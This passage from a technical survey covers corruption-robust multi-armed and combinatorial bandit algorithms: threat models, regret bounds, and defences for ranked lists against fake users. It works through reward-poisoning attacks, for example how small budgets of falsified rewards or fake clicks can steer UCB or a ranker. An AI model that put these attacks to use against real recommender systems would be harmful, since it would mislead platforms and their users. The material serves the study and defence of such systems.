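1. The learner assigns each arm a probability.
2. The environment draws a reward for every arm.
3. The adversary sees these rewards, the probabilities and the history, and may change the reward of any arm.
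4. The learner draws an arm and sees that arm's possibly false reward.

When corruption is fixed before the learner's choice, the corruption level C is the sum over all rounds of the largest change to any arm, including arms the learner did not play. In the attack model, which is the standard threat model for reward poisoning, the attacker acts after the learner's choice, and C is the sum of the changes to the played arms only.

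In the earlier two-arm example, UCB under attack plays the better arm A, whose mean is 0.7, about 108 times in 100,000 rounds, so C is about 76 in the attack model. An adversary who doesn't know when the learner will play A must set A's reward to 0 in all 100,000 rounds to carry out the same plan, which raises C to about 70,000.

Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, show that the difference in timing is equivalent to a difference in how corruption is counted. An attacker who acts after the choice could instead list in advance what it will report for each possible choice. The attack model then counts only the entry for the learner's actual choice, whereas the corruption model counts the largest entry on the list.

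The figure of 70,000 applies only to a learner that chooses at random. UCB's choices are predictable, so an adversary in the corruption model can work out when UCB is about to play A and change the reward only then. It can therefore take over UCB with a total change of about 76 in either model. For linear bandits with d features, Liu and colleagues prove that every deterministic learner must lose on the order of dC in the worst case, even with C counted over all arms. Their randomised learner reduces this to √d × C, which is a tenth as much with 100 features.

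### Why random choices stop helping

Lykouris and colleagues use randomness to dilute the corruption. Their learner runs two copies of an elimination algorithm, which plays all remaining arms in turn and permanently drops an arm once its average is clearly too low. In each round, the learner uses the slow copy with probability 1/C, where C is the total corruption, and the fast copy otherwise. If C is 1,000, only about 1 unit of corruption reaches the slow copy on average, because the adversary commits to its changes without knowing which rounds that copy will get. The slow copy therefore learns from nearly uncorrupted data, and any arm it drops is also dropped from the fast copy. When C is unknown, the learner runs about log₂ T copies, each used half as often as the one before.

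This dilution fails if the attacker can see which arm the learner played. Once false rewards have made the fast copy drop A, every further play of A comes from the slow copy. The attacker then changes only those rewards, so all its further corruption reaches the slow copy, which the dilution was meant to protect.

Adversarial bandit algorithms such as Exp3 have a similar weakness. They divide each observed reward by the probability of playing that arm, to make up for the rounds in which they did not play it. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) explains how an attacker can exploit this. If an arm has probability 0.01, changing its observed reward by 1 shifts the estimate by 100. An adversary who commits before the choice must make about 100 such changes before one takes effect, whereas an attacker who sees the choice needs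 only one. The paper's algorithm for linear bandits avoids this division.

Which model is more realistic depends on what uses up the attacker's resources. Xu, Wang and Singh (2024), in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*, prefer the attack model because a malicious user sees a recommendation before responding to it. But a fake user has to visit the site before seeing the recommendation, and many visits may show an item the attacker doesn't care about. If the visits use most of the attacker's resources, counting corruption over all arms reflects that use more closely. An attacker who intercepts every user's feedback uses resources only on the records they change.

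### Losses that no learner can avoid

In both models, some loss proportional to C is unavoidable, even for a learner that knows C. Suppose one of two arms always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. Lykouris and colleagues point out that an adversary can make the arms look identical for the first C rounds. The learner can only guess in those rounds, so it loses C/2 on average.

With m arms, an attacker who acts after the choice can do about m times as much damage as one who acts before it. The argument comes from *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020). Suppose one of ten arms, picked at random, always pays 1 and the others pay 0. Whenever the learner plays the good arm, the attacker reports 0. If C = 100, it can do this 100 times. In the first 500 rounds, at most five arms can reach 100 plays, so with probability at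 least one half, the good arm is not among them. In that case, the learner has seen only zeros and has lost more than 400 in reward.

In the corruption model, hiding the good arm costs 1 in every round, so the same budget lasts for only 100 rounds.

### Learners that know the budget

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, show that a simple method nearly achieves the lowest possible loss in the attack model. Changes totalling C can shift an average of N outcomes by at most C/N. Their elimination algorithm, which adapts one by Lykouris and colleagues, therefore widens each confidence radius to

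√(ln(2mT/δ) / N) + C/N,

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. To rule out an arm that is worse than the best by Δ, the learner has to play it until C/N is small compared with Δ. That takes on the order of C/Δ plays, each of which loses Δ, so the extra loss is of order C for each arm. The full regret bound is of order

Σᵢ ln T / Δᵢ + mC,

where the sum runs over the inferior arms. The second term matches the lower bound. The original analysis had C/Δ in place of C for each arm, although Lykouris and colleagues had already remarked that the division by Δ was unnecessary.

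The two-arm example shows the drawback of this protection. The figures below are for 100,000 rounds with δ = 2/T and ignore random variation in the averages. In the last column, the attacker reports 0 for A and 1 for B until the learner drops A. The attacker can then stop, because the learner never tries A again.

| Budget C the learner prepares for | Regret without an attack | Regret under the worst attack of size C | Total change needed to make it drop A |
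|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 320 | 120 |
| 100 | 660 | 800 | 510 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 3,200 |
| 3,000 | 7,500 | 10,900 | 8,800 |

A learner prepared for a total corruption of 1,000 withstands every attack of that size, but an attacker with 3,200 can still succeed. This is consistent with the theorems on attacks, because the total corruption required stays sublinear in T as long as the learner's own regret does. The preparation only increases the corruption an attacker needs, and it makes the learner play the worse arm about 9,900 times when nobody attacks, compared with about 1,050 times for a learner that prepares for no attack.

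### Exploration sets the price of an attack

The second and fourth columns of the table grow together, and a proof by Bogunovic and colleagues shows why. Consider two problems without noise:

| | Reward of arm 1 | Reward of arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem X | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Problem Y | 1/4 | 3/8 |

Suppose a learner's regret without an attack is at most R. In problem X, each play of arm 2 adds 1/8 to the regret, so the learner plays it at most 8R times. In problem Y, arm 2 is the better arm, but the attacker lowers its reward from 3/8 to 1/8 at each play. The learner then receives the same rewards as in problem X, so it still plays arm 2 at most 8R times. The attacker changes rewards by at most 8R × 1/4 = 2R in total. If R is 100, a total change of 200 makes the learner lose at least 12,400 over 100,000 rounds.

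No algorithm can avoid this. A learner with low regret on genuine data rarely checks arms that look bad, so the attacker only has to falsify the rewards from those few checks. A learner that checks more often forces the attacker to falsify more rewards, but it earns less when there is no attack. A learner that always picks at random between the two arms of the earlier example cannot be steered, but it loses 15,000 in reward over 100,000 rounds.

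The trade-off is most severe for a learner that does not know the budget. Suppose its regret is at most of order T^α + C^β for every budget C. Without an attack, its regret is at most of order T^α, so an attack with a budget of about that size can cause regret proportional to T. The bound can therefore hold only if αβ ≥ 1. With the usual α = 1/2, the attack term must grow at least as fast as C², and a budget of order √T is enough to cause regret proportional to T.

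Wang and colleagues nearly reach this limit with an algorithm whose phases double in length. The budget the learner prepares for eventually halves with each phase. If the algorithm wrongly drops the best arm in a late phase, it still keeps one that is almost as good. Its regret is of order √(mT) + mC², up to logarithms.

They also run several copies of a modified elimination algorithm, prepared for budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and use a selection algorithm to choose among them. One version has regret of order √(mC) × T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. This is worse for small attacks but still sublinear when C is between √T and T^(2/3), or 1,000 to 10,000 for a million rounds.

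In the corruption model, not knowing the budget matters much less. The BARBAR algorithm of Gupta, Koren and Talwar has a regret of order m(ln T)²/Δ + mC without being told C, where Δ is the smallest gap. Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, remove the factor m from its corruption term. Wang and colleagues summarise the separation between the models by the extra regret that C causes:

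| | Corruption model | Attack model |
|---|---|---|
| Budget known | order C | order mC |
| Budget unknown | order mC with BARBAR | order mC² if regret without an attack is of order √(mT) |
| Budget that causes linear regret, if unknown and m is fixed | order T | order √T for the same learner |

They tested their algorithms on ten arms with means from 0.9 down to 0.45, over 200,000 rounds and with attack budgets of up to 9,000. The algorithms that were given the budget had sublinear regret, while the two-copy algorithm by Lykouris and colleagues did poorly. Of the algorithms that were not given the budget, only the versions with a selection algorithm still had sublinear regret when the budget was 9,000.

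The theory does not explain this last result. A learner that always played the worst arm would lose 90,000 in this test. Even with all constants set to 1, every bound for unknown budgets exceeds that figure at the smallest positive budget tested, 3,000. The good performance may therefore depend on the attack used, which came from Jun and colleagues and is not necessarily the worst possible.

### Robust Thompson sampling

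The randomness in Thompson sampling does not protect it against an attacker who sees the result of each draw. Xu and colleagues protect it by making its estimates optimistic. In the ordinary version, an arm with k observations has a normal distribution of plausible means, centred on the sum of its rewards divided by k + 1 and with variance 1/(k + 1). An attacker with budget C can lower that sum by at most C, so the robust version moves the centre up by C/(k + 1). Even with false rewards, an arm's centre is then no lower than it would be in the ordinary version with genuine rewards.

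If the learner knows the corruption budget C, its regret is of order √(mT ln m) + mC. If it does not, Xu and colleagues have the learner assume a budget of √(T ln m / m). The regret then stays of order √(mT ln m) for attacks within that budget, but there is no useful guarantee for larger ones.

In the two-arm example with 100,000 rounds, this budget is about 186. The extra optimism about the worse arm B exceeds the gap of 0.3 until the learner has played B about 620 times. The learner loses about 186 in reward over those plays, the same as the budget, whether or not anyone attacks.

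The regret bound for each inferior arm contains the factor 72(e⁶⁴ + 5), or about 4 × 10²⁹, so the theorem is useful only for showing how regret grows. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and ran simulations with five arms and 5,000 rounds, for which the default budget is about 40. Under attacks totaling 25, the regret of ordinary UCB and Thompson sampling rose rapidly throughout the run, while the robust versions soon settled on the best arm. Under larger attacks, the regret of the version given C grew roughly in proportion to C. The regret of the version not given C rose sharply once the attacks passed a threshold, as the theory predicts.

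### True rewards and corrupted rewards

The regret bounds also differ in which rewards they count. Lykouris and colleagues mainly count the corrupted rewards, which makes sense if, for example, an advertiser pays for a fraudulent click and the platform keeps the money. Wang and colleagues count the true rewards, which suits fake restaurant reviews, because they don't change the quality of the restaurant.

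The two measures differ by at most a constant multiple of C, which can be large. Suppose an adversary sets A's reward to 0 in all 100,000 rounds and the learner always plays B. The learner's regret is zero under the corrupted rewards but 30,000 under the true rewards. If the attacker changes only the rewards the learner sees, the regret is about 30,000 by either measure, because the changes add up to little.

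The simple argument that a loss of C/2 is unavoidable works only when loss is measured in true rewards. If both arms give the same corrupted reward during the first C rounds, the learner loses no corrupted reward by guessing between them. For loss measured in corrupted rewards, Lykouris and colleagues prove a more limited result. If a learner's expected regret on uncorrupted two-arm problems is of order ln T, some corrupted problem causes it a loss of order C with at least a constant probability. The expected loss can be smaller, because runs in which the learner does better than any single arm offset the bad ones. When the gaps between the arms are fixed, corruption adds only a term of order √(C ln T) to the expected regret of an algorithm by Zimmert and Seldin.

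## Defences when the reward is a sum over base arms

When the reward is a sum, the error in a super arm's estimated value is the sum of up to K errors in the estimates of its base arms. A learner can allow for false outcomes by widening every confidence interval. It can also draw its super arms at random, so that most of the corruption has no effect if the adversary must choose it before the draw.

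### Base arms that promote themselves

Dong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Bandits under Strategic Manipulations*, study base arms that act in their own interest. On a crowdsourcing platform, for example, each worker is a base arm, and the platform picks several workers for each task. A worker who wants more tasks can make their answers look better than they are. In the model, a chosen base arm can add any positive amount to its own outcome, but its total additions over the run may not exceed its budget. The learner knows only the largest of these budgets, B.

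Their algorithm, SCUCB, is CUCB with the confidence radius

√(3 ln t / (2Tᵢ)) + B/Tᵢ,

where Tᵢ is again the number of observations of base arm i. If B is 20, the second term adds 0.2 to the radius after 100 observations and 0.01 after 2,000. Wang and colleagues widen the radius in the same way for ordinary bandits.

The regret proof follows the one for CUCB. The learner stops playing a bad super arm with gap Δ once twice the radius is below Δ/K for each of its base arms, which takes at most 6K² ln T / Δ² + 8KB/Δ observations per base arm. If all bad super arms have the same gap, the regret is at most about

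6mK² ln T / Δ + 8mKB.

The paper shortens this to order m log T + mB, which hides K and the gap. For 10 items from 50, a gap of 0.5 and B = 100, the full expression is about 1.2 million after a million rounds, when the learner can have lost at most 500,000. After 100 million rounds it is 1.5 million, or 3% of the possible loss. (These figures assume genuine outcomes between 0 and 1. The paper allows noisier ones, for which its radius is too narrow.)

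The extra term is unnecessary when base arms only inflate their own outcomes. Inflation can only raise optimistic values, so it never makes the best super arm look worse than it is, and the proof for plain CUCB still works. Inflation raises an average by at most B/Tᵢ, so CUCB stops choosing the bad super arms after a similar number of observations, without needing B as an input.

The extra term helps against an attacker who lowers the outcomes of good base arms. The proof by Dong and colleagues needs only that each average is off by at most its radius, in either direction. It therefore also covers an attacker who acts after the learner's choice and may raise or lower outcomes, as long as the changes to each base arm total at most B. This makes SCUCB the only one of the four defences here with a guarantee against the standard reward poisoning attacker, though the paper does not say so.

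Self-promotion needs a much larger budget than that attack. Dong and colleagues prove that an inferior arm needs a budget proportional to the number of plays it gains beyond the order of ln T that UCB gives it anyway. In the earlier example with means of 0.7 and 0.4, the worse arm would have to add a total of about 15,000 to its own rewards to be played in half of 100,000 rounds. An attacker who lowers the better arm's rewards can get the worse arm played in nearly all of those rounds with a total change of about 76. The base arms cannot observe each other's outcomes, and the lower bound carries over to super arms only if their members collude.

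In simulations of 5,000 rounds, with two base arms chosen from 10 or 20 and B between 70 and 130, SCUCB had 8% to 31% less regret than CUCB. On real data from workers who labelled Amazon reviews, its advantage was at most 2.3%, and in two of nine tests on film ratings, ordinary UCB earned more reward. The simulations scaled down the exploration bonus of both algorithms by a tuned factor. The guarantee for CUCB no longer holds with a smaller bonus, so SCUCB's extra term may have helped simply by making the learner explore more.

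Pricing is another defence against self-interested arms. In a model by Braverman and colleagues, which Dong and colleagues discuss, each arm keeps part of the reward it produces, and standard algorithms can leave the learner with almost nothing. Braverman and colleagues propose a remedy similar to a second-price auction, in which the learner plays the best arm but demands only what the second-best could have paid. This works on arms that gain from being played, but not on an outsider who falsifies other people's ratings, because the outsider has no payment to lose.

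### Epochs and random draws

BARBAR ("bad arms get recourse"), Gupta, Koren and Talwar's algorithm for ordinary bandits, never eliminates an arm, so a good arm that false rewards have made look bad can recover. In each epoch, the learner plays each arm i about λ/Dᵢ² times, with all plays in random order, where Dᵢ is the arm's estimated gap from the previous epoch and λ is a logarithmic factor. An arm that seems 0.5 worse than the best arm gets 4λ plays, and one that seems 0.05 worse gets 400λ. This is roughly enough to measure each gap to within a fixed fraction of its size.

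Playing arms in random order dilutes the corruption, as in the two-copy algorithm by Lykouris and colleagues. Suppose an epoch has 10,000 rounds and the learner plays a certain arm in about 100 of them. An adversary who must commit before each draw lowers that arm's reward by a total of 500, spread evenly over the epoch. The rewards the learner observes fall by only about 5 in total, so the arm's average falls by about 0.05. In general, a total corruption of C over an epoch of N rounds shifts an arm's average by about C/N, however rarely the learner plays it.

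BARBAR has a weakness that explains the factor m in its corruption term. Suppose there are 50 arms and every arm but the best is worse by Δ, so BARBAR plays the best arm in nearly all N rounds of an epoch. An adversary that lowers the best arm's reward by Δ in every round, for a total corruption of ΔN, can make all 50 arms look equally good. BARBAR then plays each arm about 4N times in the next epoch. The learner loses about 49 × 4NΔ, which is 196 times the corruption.

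### CBARBAR

Xu and Li adapted BARBAR to super arms and removed this weakness. Their algorithm, CBARBAR, defines the gap of base arm i as the loss from playing the best super arm that contains i. For every base arm it keeps an estimate Dᵢ of this gap, which starts at 1, and a representative super arm Zᵢ that contains i. It also keeps a super arm Z* that currently looks best. Epoch s works as follows:

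1. Plan λK²/Dᵢ² plays of each Zᵢ and λK²m × 2^((s−1)/2) plays of Z*. The sum of these numbers is the length of the epoch.
2. In each round, draw one of these super arms at random, with probability proportional to its planned plays.
3. At the end of the epoch, estimate the mean of base arm i from the rounds in which the draw was Zᵢ.
4. Ask the oracle for a high estimate of the best super arm's value and, for each i, a low estimate of the value of the best super arm that contains i. The difference is the new Dᵢ.
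5. If the new Dᵢ is below 2^(−s/4) or below half its old value, raise it to the larger of the two.
6. Choose new super arms Zᵢ and Z* for the next epoch, again using low estimates.

The factor K² appears because errors in K estimates add up, so each base arm's mean must be estimated K times as accurately. The floor of 2^(−s/4) in step 5 keeps the learner from relying on very small estimated gaps too early. After 20 epochs, for example, no estimated gap can be below 1/32. Without a floor, false outcomes could make a bad base arm look almost perfect and cause the learner to play it a very large number of times.

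The other limit in step 5 is that an estimated gap can at most halve from one epoch to the next, so the planned plays of Zᵢ can at most quadruple. In an ordinary bandit, this makes the next epoch at most four times as long as the current one, and corrupting a whole epoch no longer causes a loss 196 times as large. This reduces BARBAR's corruption term from order mC to order C.

For larger super arms, the proof doesn't need the cap. The floor already limits each Zᵢ to λK² × 2^((s−1)/2) plays, so all m together never get more plays than Z*. The adversary can change the length of any epoch by at most a factor of two.

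The regret is of order

C + K²m (log T)² / Δ,

where Δ is the smallest positive gap. One logarithm comes from λ and the other from the number of epochs. The corruption term stays at order C because the effect of old corruption on the estimates halves with each epoch, while the epochs grow only by a factor of about √2. The loss caused by one corrupted epoch therefore shrinks to about 71% of its previous size each time, and the sum over all later epochs is a constant multiple of the corruption.

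CBARBAR calls the oracle only between epochs, on the order of m log T times for m base arms and T rounds. With 50 base arms and a million rounds, it makes at most about 1,500 calls, compared with a million for CUCB. CBARBAR needs an exact oracle. Xu and Li also give an algorithm for approximate oracles, but its guarantee assumes uncorrupted outcomes.

The constants in the proof are far too large for practical use. When choosing 10 items from 50 over a million rounds, λ is about 34,000 and the first epoch would last 337 million rounds. Xu and Li set λ to 12 in their experiments, let the epochs grow faster and used all observations of a base arm instead of only those from Zᵢ.

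### Regularised-leader methods

Xu and Li compared CBARBAR with HYBRID, a follow-the-regularised-leader algorithm that Zimmert, Luo and Wei published in 2019. In each round, HYBRID sets the probability xᵢ of including each base arm i in the super arm, then draws a super arm at random in a way that gives those probabilities. If the learner chooses two items from three, the probabilities might be 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. The learner achieves them by playing items 1 and 2 with probability 0.6, items 1 and 3 with probability 0.3, and items 2 and 3 with probability 0.1.

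Let L̂ᵢ be the estimated total loss of base arm i so far. HYBRID picks the achievable probabilities that minimize

Σᵢ xᵢL̂ᵢ + √t × Σᵢ [−√xᵢ + γ(1 − xᵢ) ln(1 − xᵢ)],

where γ is a parameter between 0 and 1. The first sum alone would always select the super arm with the lowest estimated loss, the leader. The second sum is the regulariser. It keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1, because its slope becomes infinitely steep there.

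As the losses accumulate, the first sum dominates. When the learner chooses exactly K of m base arms, the probability of choosing an inferior base arm with gap Δᵢ in round t eventually becomes about 1/(4tΔᵢ²). For a gap of 0.1, that is roughly 1 in 40,000 in round one million. Over T rounds, these probabilities add up to an expected number of plays that grows with ln T, as for CUCB, although the algorithm does not require outcomes to come from a fixed distribution.

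A short calculation explains its tolerance of corruption. Measure the regret R in the outcomes the learner sees, and let C add up the K largest changes in each round. In simplified form, two bounds hold for some constant a, with i running over the base arms outside the best super arm:

- For any sequence of outcomes, R is at most the sum over t and i of a√(xᵢ/t).
- If the outcomes are genuine apart from the corruption, R is at least the sum over t and i of Δᵢxᵢ, minus 2C.

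Doubling the upper bound and subtracting the lower one gives

R ≤ Σₜ Σᵢ (2a√(xᵢ/t) − Δᵢxᵢ) + 2C.

Each bracket is at most a²/(Δᵢt), whatever xᵢ is, so the total is at most about a² ln T × Σᵢ 1/Δᵢ + 2C. The learner does not need to know C or detect corruption. *Multi-Play Combinatorial Semi-Bandit Problem* (2025) extends this argument to learners that may play the same base arm several times in one round.

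The same calculation shows why these methods usually assume a single best super arm. If two super arms tie for best, a base arm that belongs to only one of them can have a gap of 0. Nothing in its bracket then offsets the positive term, and the sum can grow with √T.

According to Xu and Li, HYBRID's regret is of order C + Km log T / Δ, where the second term is smaller than CBARBAR's by a factor of K log T. The drawback is that the learner has to solve the minimization, a convex program, in every round. This is manageable when the learner chooses any K of m base arms, but for a family such as spanning trees, the set of achievable probabilities is complicated and solving the program can be prohibitively slow. Xu and Li tested HYBRID only on the K-of-m case because it was unclear how to implement it for others.

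In the tests, the learner chose 3 of 7 base arms in each of 10 million rounds. The good base arms had a mean of 0.6 and the others 0.4. The adversary swapped these means until it had used up its budget, either from the first round or whenever the learner had become likely to choose well. The figures show the worse of the two results.

| Total corruption | Regret of HYBRID | Regret of CBARBAR |
|---|---|---|
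| 0 | 800 | 9,816 |
| 6,000 | 10,544 | 17,046 |
| 30,000 | 44,982 | 43,278 |

HYBRID took 45 minutes and CBARBAR took 5. With 100 base arms and 30 million rounds, CBARBAR finished in 15 minutes, while Xu and Li stopped HYBRID after 12 hours. CBARBAR loses much more reward than HYBRID when there is no corruption and about the same amount when there is a lot.

Ito in 2021 and Tsuchiya, Ito and Honda in 2023 developed more algorithms of this type, which adapt to how much the losses vary. *Efficient Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithms for Contextual Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2025) applies the approach to problems in which the best super arm depends on changing information, such as who is visiting a site. Its adversarial guarantee requires losses that don't depend on the learner's actions.

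### BARBAT

CBARBAR limits how far an adversary can lengthen an epoch. In *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, an earlier version of their published paper, Hu and Chen (2025) instead set the length of every epoch in advance. Their algorithm, BARBAT, gives the arm that looked best in the previous epoch all the rounds that the other arms do not need.

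In an ordinary bandit, epoch s lasts mλ × 4^(s−1) rounds, where λ now grows slowly with s. Each epoch is between 4 and 4.67 times as long as the previous one, regardless of the outcomes the learner has seen. In the earlier example with 50 arms, the adversary still needs ΔN of corruption to corrupt an epoch of N rounds. But the learner now loses at most about 4.67 times that amount in the next epoch, instead of 196 times.

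The trusted arm may be bad even without corruption. Early epochs are too short to reveal a small gap, so the learner might play an inferior arm for most of an epoch. After about log₂(8/Δ) epochs (six or seven for Δ = 0.1), the epochs are long enough to detect the smallest gap Δ, and only corruption or bad luck can cause this mistake. The resulting term in the regret bound depends on m and Δ but not on T.

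BARBAT also lowers the permitted probability of error from one epoch to the next, so the expected loss from such errors does not grow as epochs get longer. The learner therefore does not need to know T. Ghaffari et al. (2025), in *Multi-Agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, also fixed the epoch lengths, independently, but used the same error probability for the whole run. Hu and Chen give the regret of that method as order C + m(log T)²/Δ. In BARBAT's bound, the sum of 1/Δᵢ replaces m/Δ in the term that grows with T. With one gap of 0.01 and 48 gaps of 0.5, the sum is 196, compared with 5,000 for m/Δ.

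### Choosing exactly K of m with BARBAT

The combinatorial version, DS-BARBAT, applies when every set of exactly K base arms is a super arm. An epoch now lasts mλ × 4^(s−1) / K rounds, because each round yields K observations. Each base arm outside the current top K appears in an average of λ/Dᵢ² of these rounds, and the top K share the remaining places equally.

Suppose the learner lists 10 items from 50 and has reached the fifth epoch. If each of the 40 outside items has an estimated gap of 0.25, each appears with probability 0.0125. Together they fill half a place per round on average, so each of the top ten appears in 95% of rounds. The printed algorithm draws a single arm with these probabilities, but they add up to K (here 10), so they only make sense as each item's chance of being in the set. Drawing a random set with given probabilities is easy here and requires no convex program.

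The regret is of order

KC + Σᵢ log T log(mT) / Δᵢ + mK log(1/Δ) log(m/Δ) / Δ,

where Δᵢ is the difference between the K-th best mean and the mean of an inferior base arm i, and C adds up the largest change in each round. The first epoch in this example would last about 24,500 rounds with the constants from the proof, compared with 337 million for CBARBAR. But the corruption term in the proof has a constant of 2,880, so for lists of ten items the bound allows a loss of 28,800 per unit of corruption.

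In the experiments for Hu and Chen's published paper, the learner chose 3 of 12 or 4 of 16 base arms, and results were averaged over 50 runs. DS-BARBAT had clearly lower regret than HYBRID and three algorithms from the later regularised-leader papers, even though those four algorithms have bounds better than BARBAT's by a factor of log T. Xu and Li found that HYBRID did far better than an epoch-based method when there was no corruption, but their runs were 200 times as long, assuming Hu and Chen's semi-bandit tests had the same 50,000 rounds as their other tests.

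The published version also extends BARBAT to general families of super arms, with regret of order KC + K²(log T)² Σ 1/Δᵢ, where the sum is over at most m gaps. Hu and Chen emphasize that their methods are easier to run in parallel than regularised-leader methods. Because the learner changes its probabilities only between epochs, several servers can draw super arms from the same probabilities and combine their observations afterwards.

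### Why some bounds contain C and others KC

The corruption term is C in Xu and Li's bound and KC in Hu and Chen's, but they define C differently. Xu and Li add up the K largest changes in each round, while Hu and Chen count only the largest, so the extra factor of K does not mean that one learner loses K times as much as the other. Call these totals C_sum and C_max. Since C_sum is at most K × C_max, a bound of order C_sum implies one of order K × C_max.

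Suppose a learner picks 10 items per round and the adversary changes outcomes by 1 in each of 1,000 rounds:

| Items changed per round | C_sum | C_max | K × C_max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The two bounds agree if the adversary changes ten items at a time. If it changes only one, Xu and Li's bound is ten times tighter. The choice of definition also explains why Xu and Li give HYBRID's corruption term as C and Hu and Chen give it as KC.

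The factor K is unavoidable when C means C_max. Suppose ten good items always have outcome 1, ten bad ones always have outcome 0, and the learner picks K = 10 items per round. The adversary reports 1 for all twenty in the first 1,000 rounds. The learner can only guess which items are good, so it picks five bad ones per round on average and loses 5,000 in total. C_max is 1,000 and C_sum is 10,000, so the loss equals both K × C_max / 2 and C_sum / 2.

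### How the guarantees compare

The following table leaves out constants and the part of BARBAT's bound that does not grow with T.

| Defence | Super arms | Order of regret | Corruption measure | Adversary acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCUCB | any family | K²m log T / Δ + KmB, if all gaps are equal | total change to any one base arm, counted only when played | after the choice |
| CBARBAR | any family with an exact oracle | K²m (log T)² / Δ + C | K largest changes per round | before the choice |
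| HYBRID | any family for which the convex program is solvable | Km log T / Δ + C | K largest changes per round | before the choice |
| HYBRID and later regularised-leader methods | exactly K of m | Σᵢ log T / Δᵢ + KC | largest change per round | before the choice |
| DS-BARBAT | exactly K of m | Σᵢ (log T)² / Δᵢ + KC | largest change per round | before the choice |

For lists of 10 items chosen from 50, with every Δᵢ equal to 0.1 and all constants set to 1, the corruption-free parts of the bounds after a million rounds are about 5,500 for the regularised-leader methods on this family, 170,000 for DS-BARBAT (including the part missing from the table) and 9.5 million for CBARBAR. The CBARBAR figure is above the most a learner could lose in that time, which is a million.

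SCUCB requires B as an input, and an attacker with a larger budget can still defeat it. If the attacker can make changes totalling C, all on one base arm, the learner has to set B to C, and the corruption term becomes KmC.

The other defences have no such protection against an attacker who sees the super arm before changing the outcomes. If the attacker reports 0 for every base arm outside a target with a positive attack gap G, CBARBAR plays other super arms only about K²m(log T)²/G² times, up to constants, and the attacker alters at most K outcomes each time. An adversary who acts before the learner chooses would need a C that grows linearly with T to carry out the same attack.

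None of the theorems covers general triggering, because all of them assume that every base arm in the chosen super arm produces an outcome. SCUCB's proof counts each play of a bad super arm as a new observation of its least observed base arm. CBARBAR divides the sum of the outcomes from base arm i by the planned number of plays of Zᵢ. If Zᵢ triggered i in only 1% of rounds, the estimated mean would be about a hundredth of the true one. Dividing by the actual number of observations would correct this, but the learner would need about 100 times as many plays for the same accuracy. The theorems also do not account for false clicks that change which outcomes the learner sees, as can happen in ranked lists.

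## Defences for ranked lists with corrupted clicks

Most learners designed to withstand false outcomes under random triggering are for ranked lists. The non-additive reward causes little trouble there, because the best list is still the K items with the highest click probabilities. The feedback prevents defences for additive rewards from carrying over.

A ranker chooses which items to show, but users may not read all of them. SCUCB's proof therefore fails if the least observed base arm is an item in tenth place, because playing the list may yield no observation of it. Regularised-leader methods have to correct for the probability of observing each item, which in the cascade model depends on the unknown click probabilities of the items above it. A false click also affects several records at once, because a fake user who clicks the fifth item makes the learner record rejections of the four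 above it.

The rankers below deal with this last problem by counting corrupted rounds. In this section, C is the number of rounds with false feedback, however many items each round affects, so each item's record contains at most C false outcomes.

### Fake users

*Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues, 2020) studies a shop that ranks all m of its products. Customers read from the top, may leave after any product, and stop when they click. The shop sees the click and where the customer left. C of its T visitors are fake, and each of these may click any one product or none. Whoever controls the fake visitors knows everything that happened in earlier rounds but doesn't see the current ranking.

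They first prove that a few fake users can defeat UCB. Suppose two products have click probabilities of 1 and 0.5, and real customers look only at the top product. In a run of T rounds, the fake users click nothing for 2(ln T)² rounds, then spend another 2(ln T)² rounds clicking the worse product whenever it is on top. UCB then keeps the worse product on top, and real customers never see the better one. When T is one million, this takes about 760 fake users. The attack by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, published five years later, has the same two phases.

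The first defence, FAR (Fake-Aware Ranking), requires C to be known. It widens each product's confidence radius by C/N, where N is the number of observations, and records that one product beats another once their intervals no longer overlap. Every later ranking follows these recorded results and, where they don't settle the order, puts the least observed product first. The regret is of order m²C plus the sum of ln(mT)/Δ over all pairs of products, where Δ is the gap between the two click probabilities. FAR is deterministic, so an attacker who knows the history can already predict the next ranking. Seeing that ranking therefore gives the attacker little extra information, and the regret bound should still hold.

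The second defence, FORC (Fake-Oblivious Ranking with Cross-Learning), does not need to know C. Like the layered learner of Lykouris and colleagues, it runs about log₂ T levels and uses level ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). High levels meet few fake users but learn slowly, so FORC shares information in both directions:

- When a level concludes that one product beats another, all lower levels adopt the conclusion. If this makes a lower level's conclusions circular, FORC discards that level and all those below it.
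- Each level also uses the observations of lower levels, with a weight of 2^(−ℓ). This speeds up learning but lets in few false clicks.

With high probability, only a logarithmic number of fake users reach each level from log₂ C upwards. The regret is of order (m²C + ln T) times the sum of ln(mT)/Δ over all pairs.

In a simulation with two million visitors, about 20,000 were fake. The fake visitors arrived early and promoted the sixth and seventh best of ten products, while customers looked at only the top four. A UCB ranker settled on a list with the promoted products. FAR and FORC recovered, and FORC had the lower regret even though it was not given C.

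The theory does not explain this success. For C = 20,000, it guarantees protection only for levels 15 and above, and level 15 would choose the ranking in about 61 of the two million rounds. In the run that Golrezaei and colleagues describe, level 4 made the correction when it learned that the best product beat the sixth. This contradicted level 1's results, so FORC discarded level 1. FAR's guarantee is also uninformative here, because its corruption term alone allows a loss of up to 7.2 million clicks.

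### Elimination by position

*Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the usual cascade problem, in which the learner picks K of m items. Its elimination rule bars an item from position k once k others are clearly better, whereas a simple rule would drop an item only once K others are clearly better. The learner fills each position with the least observed item still allowed there.

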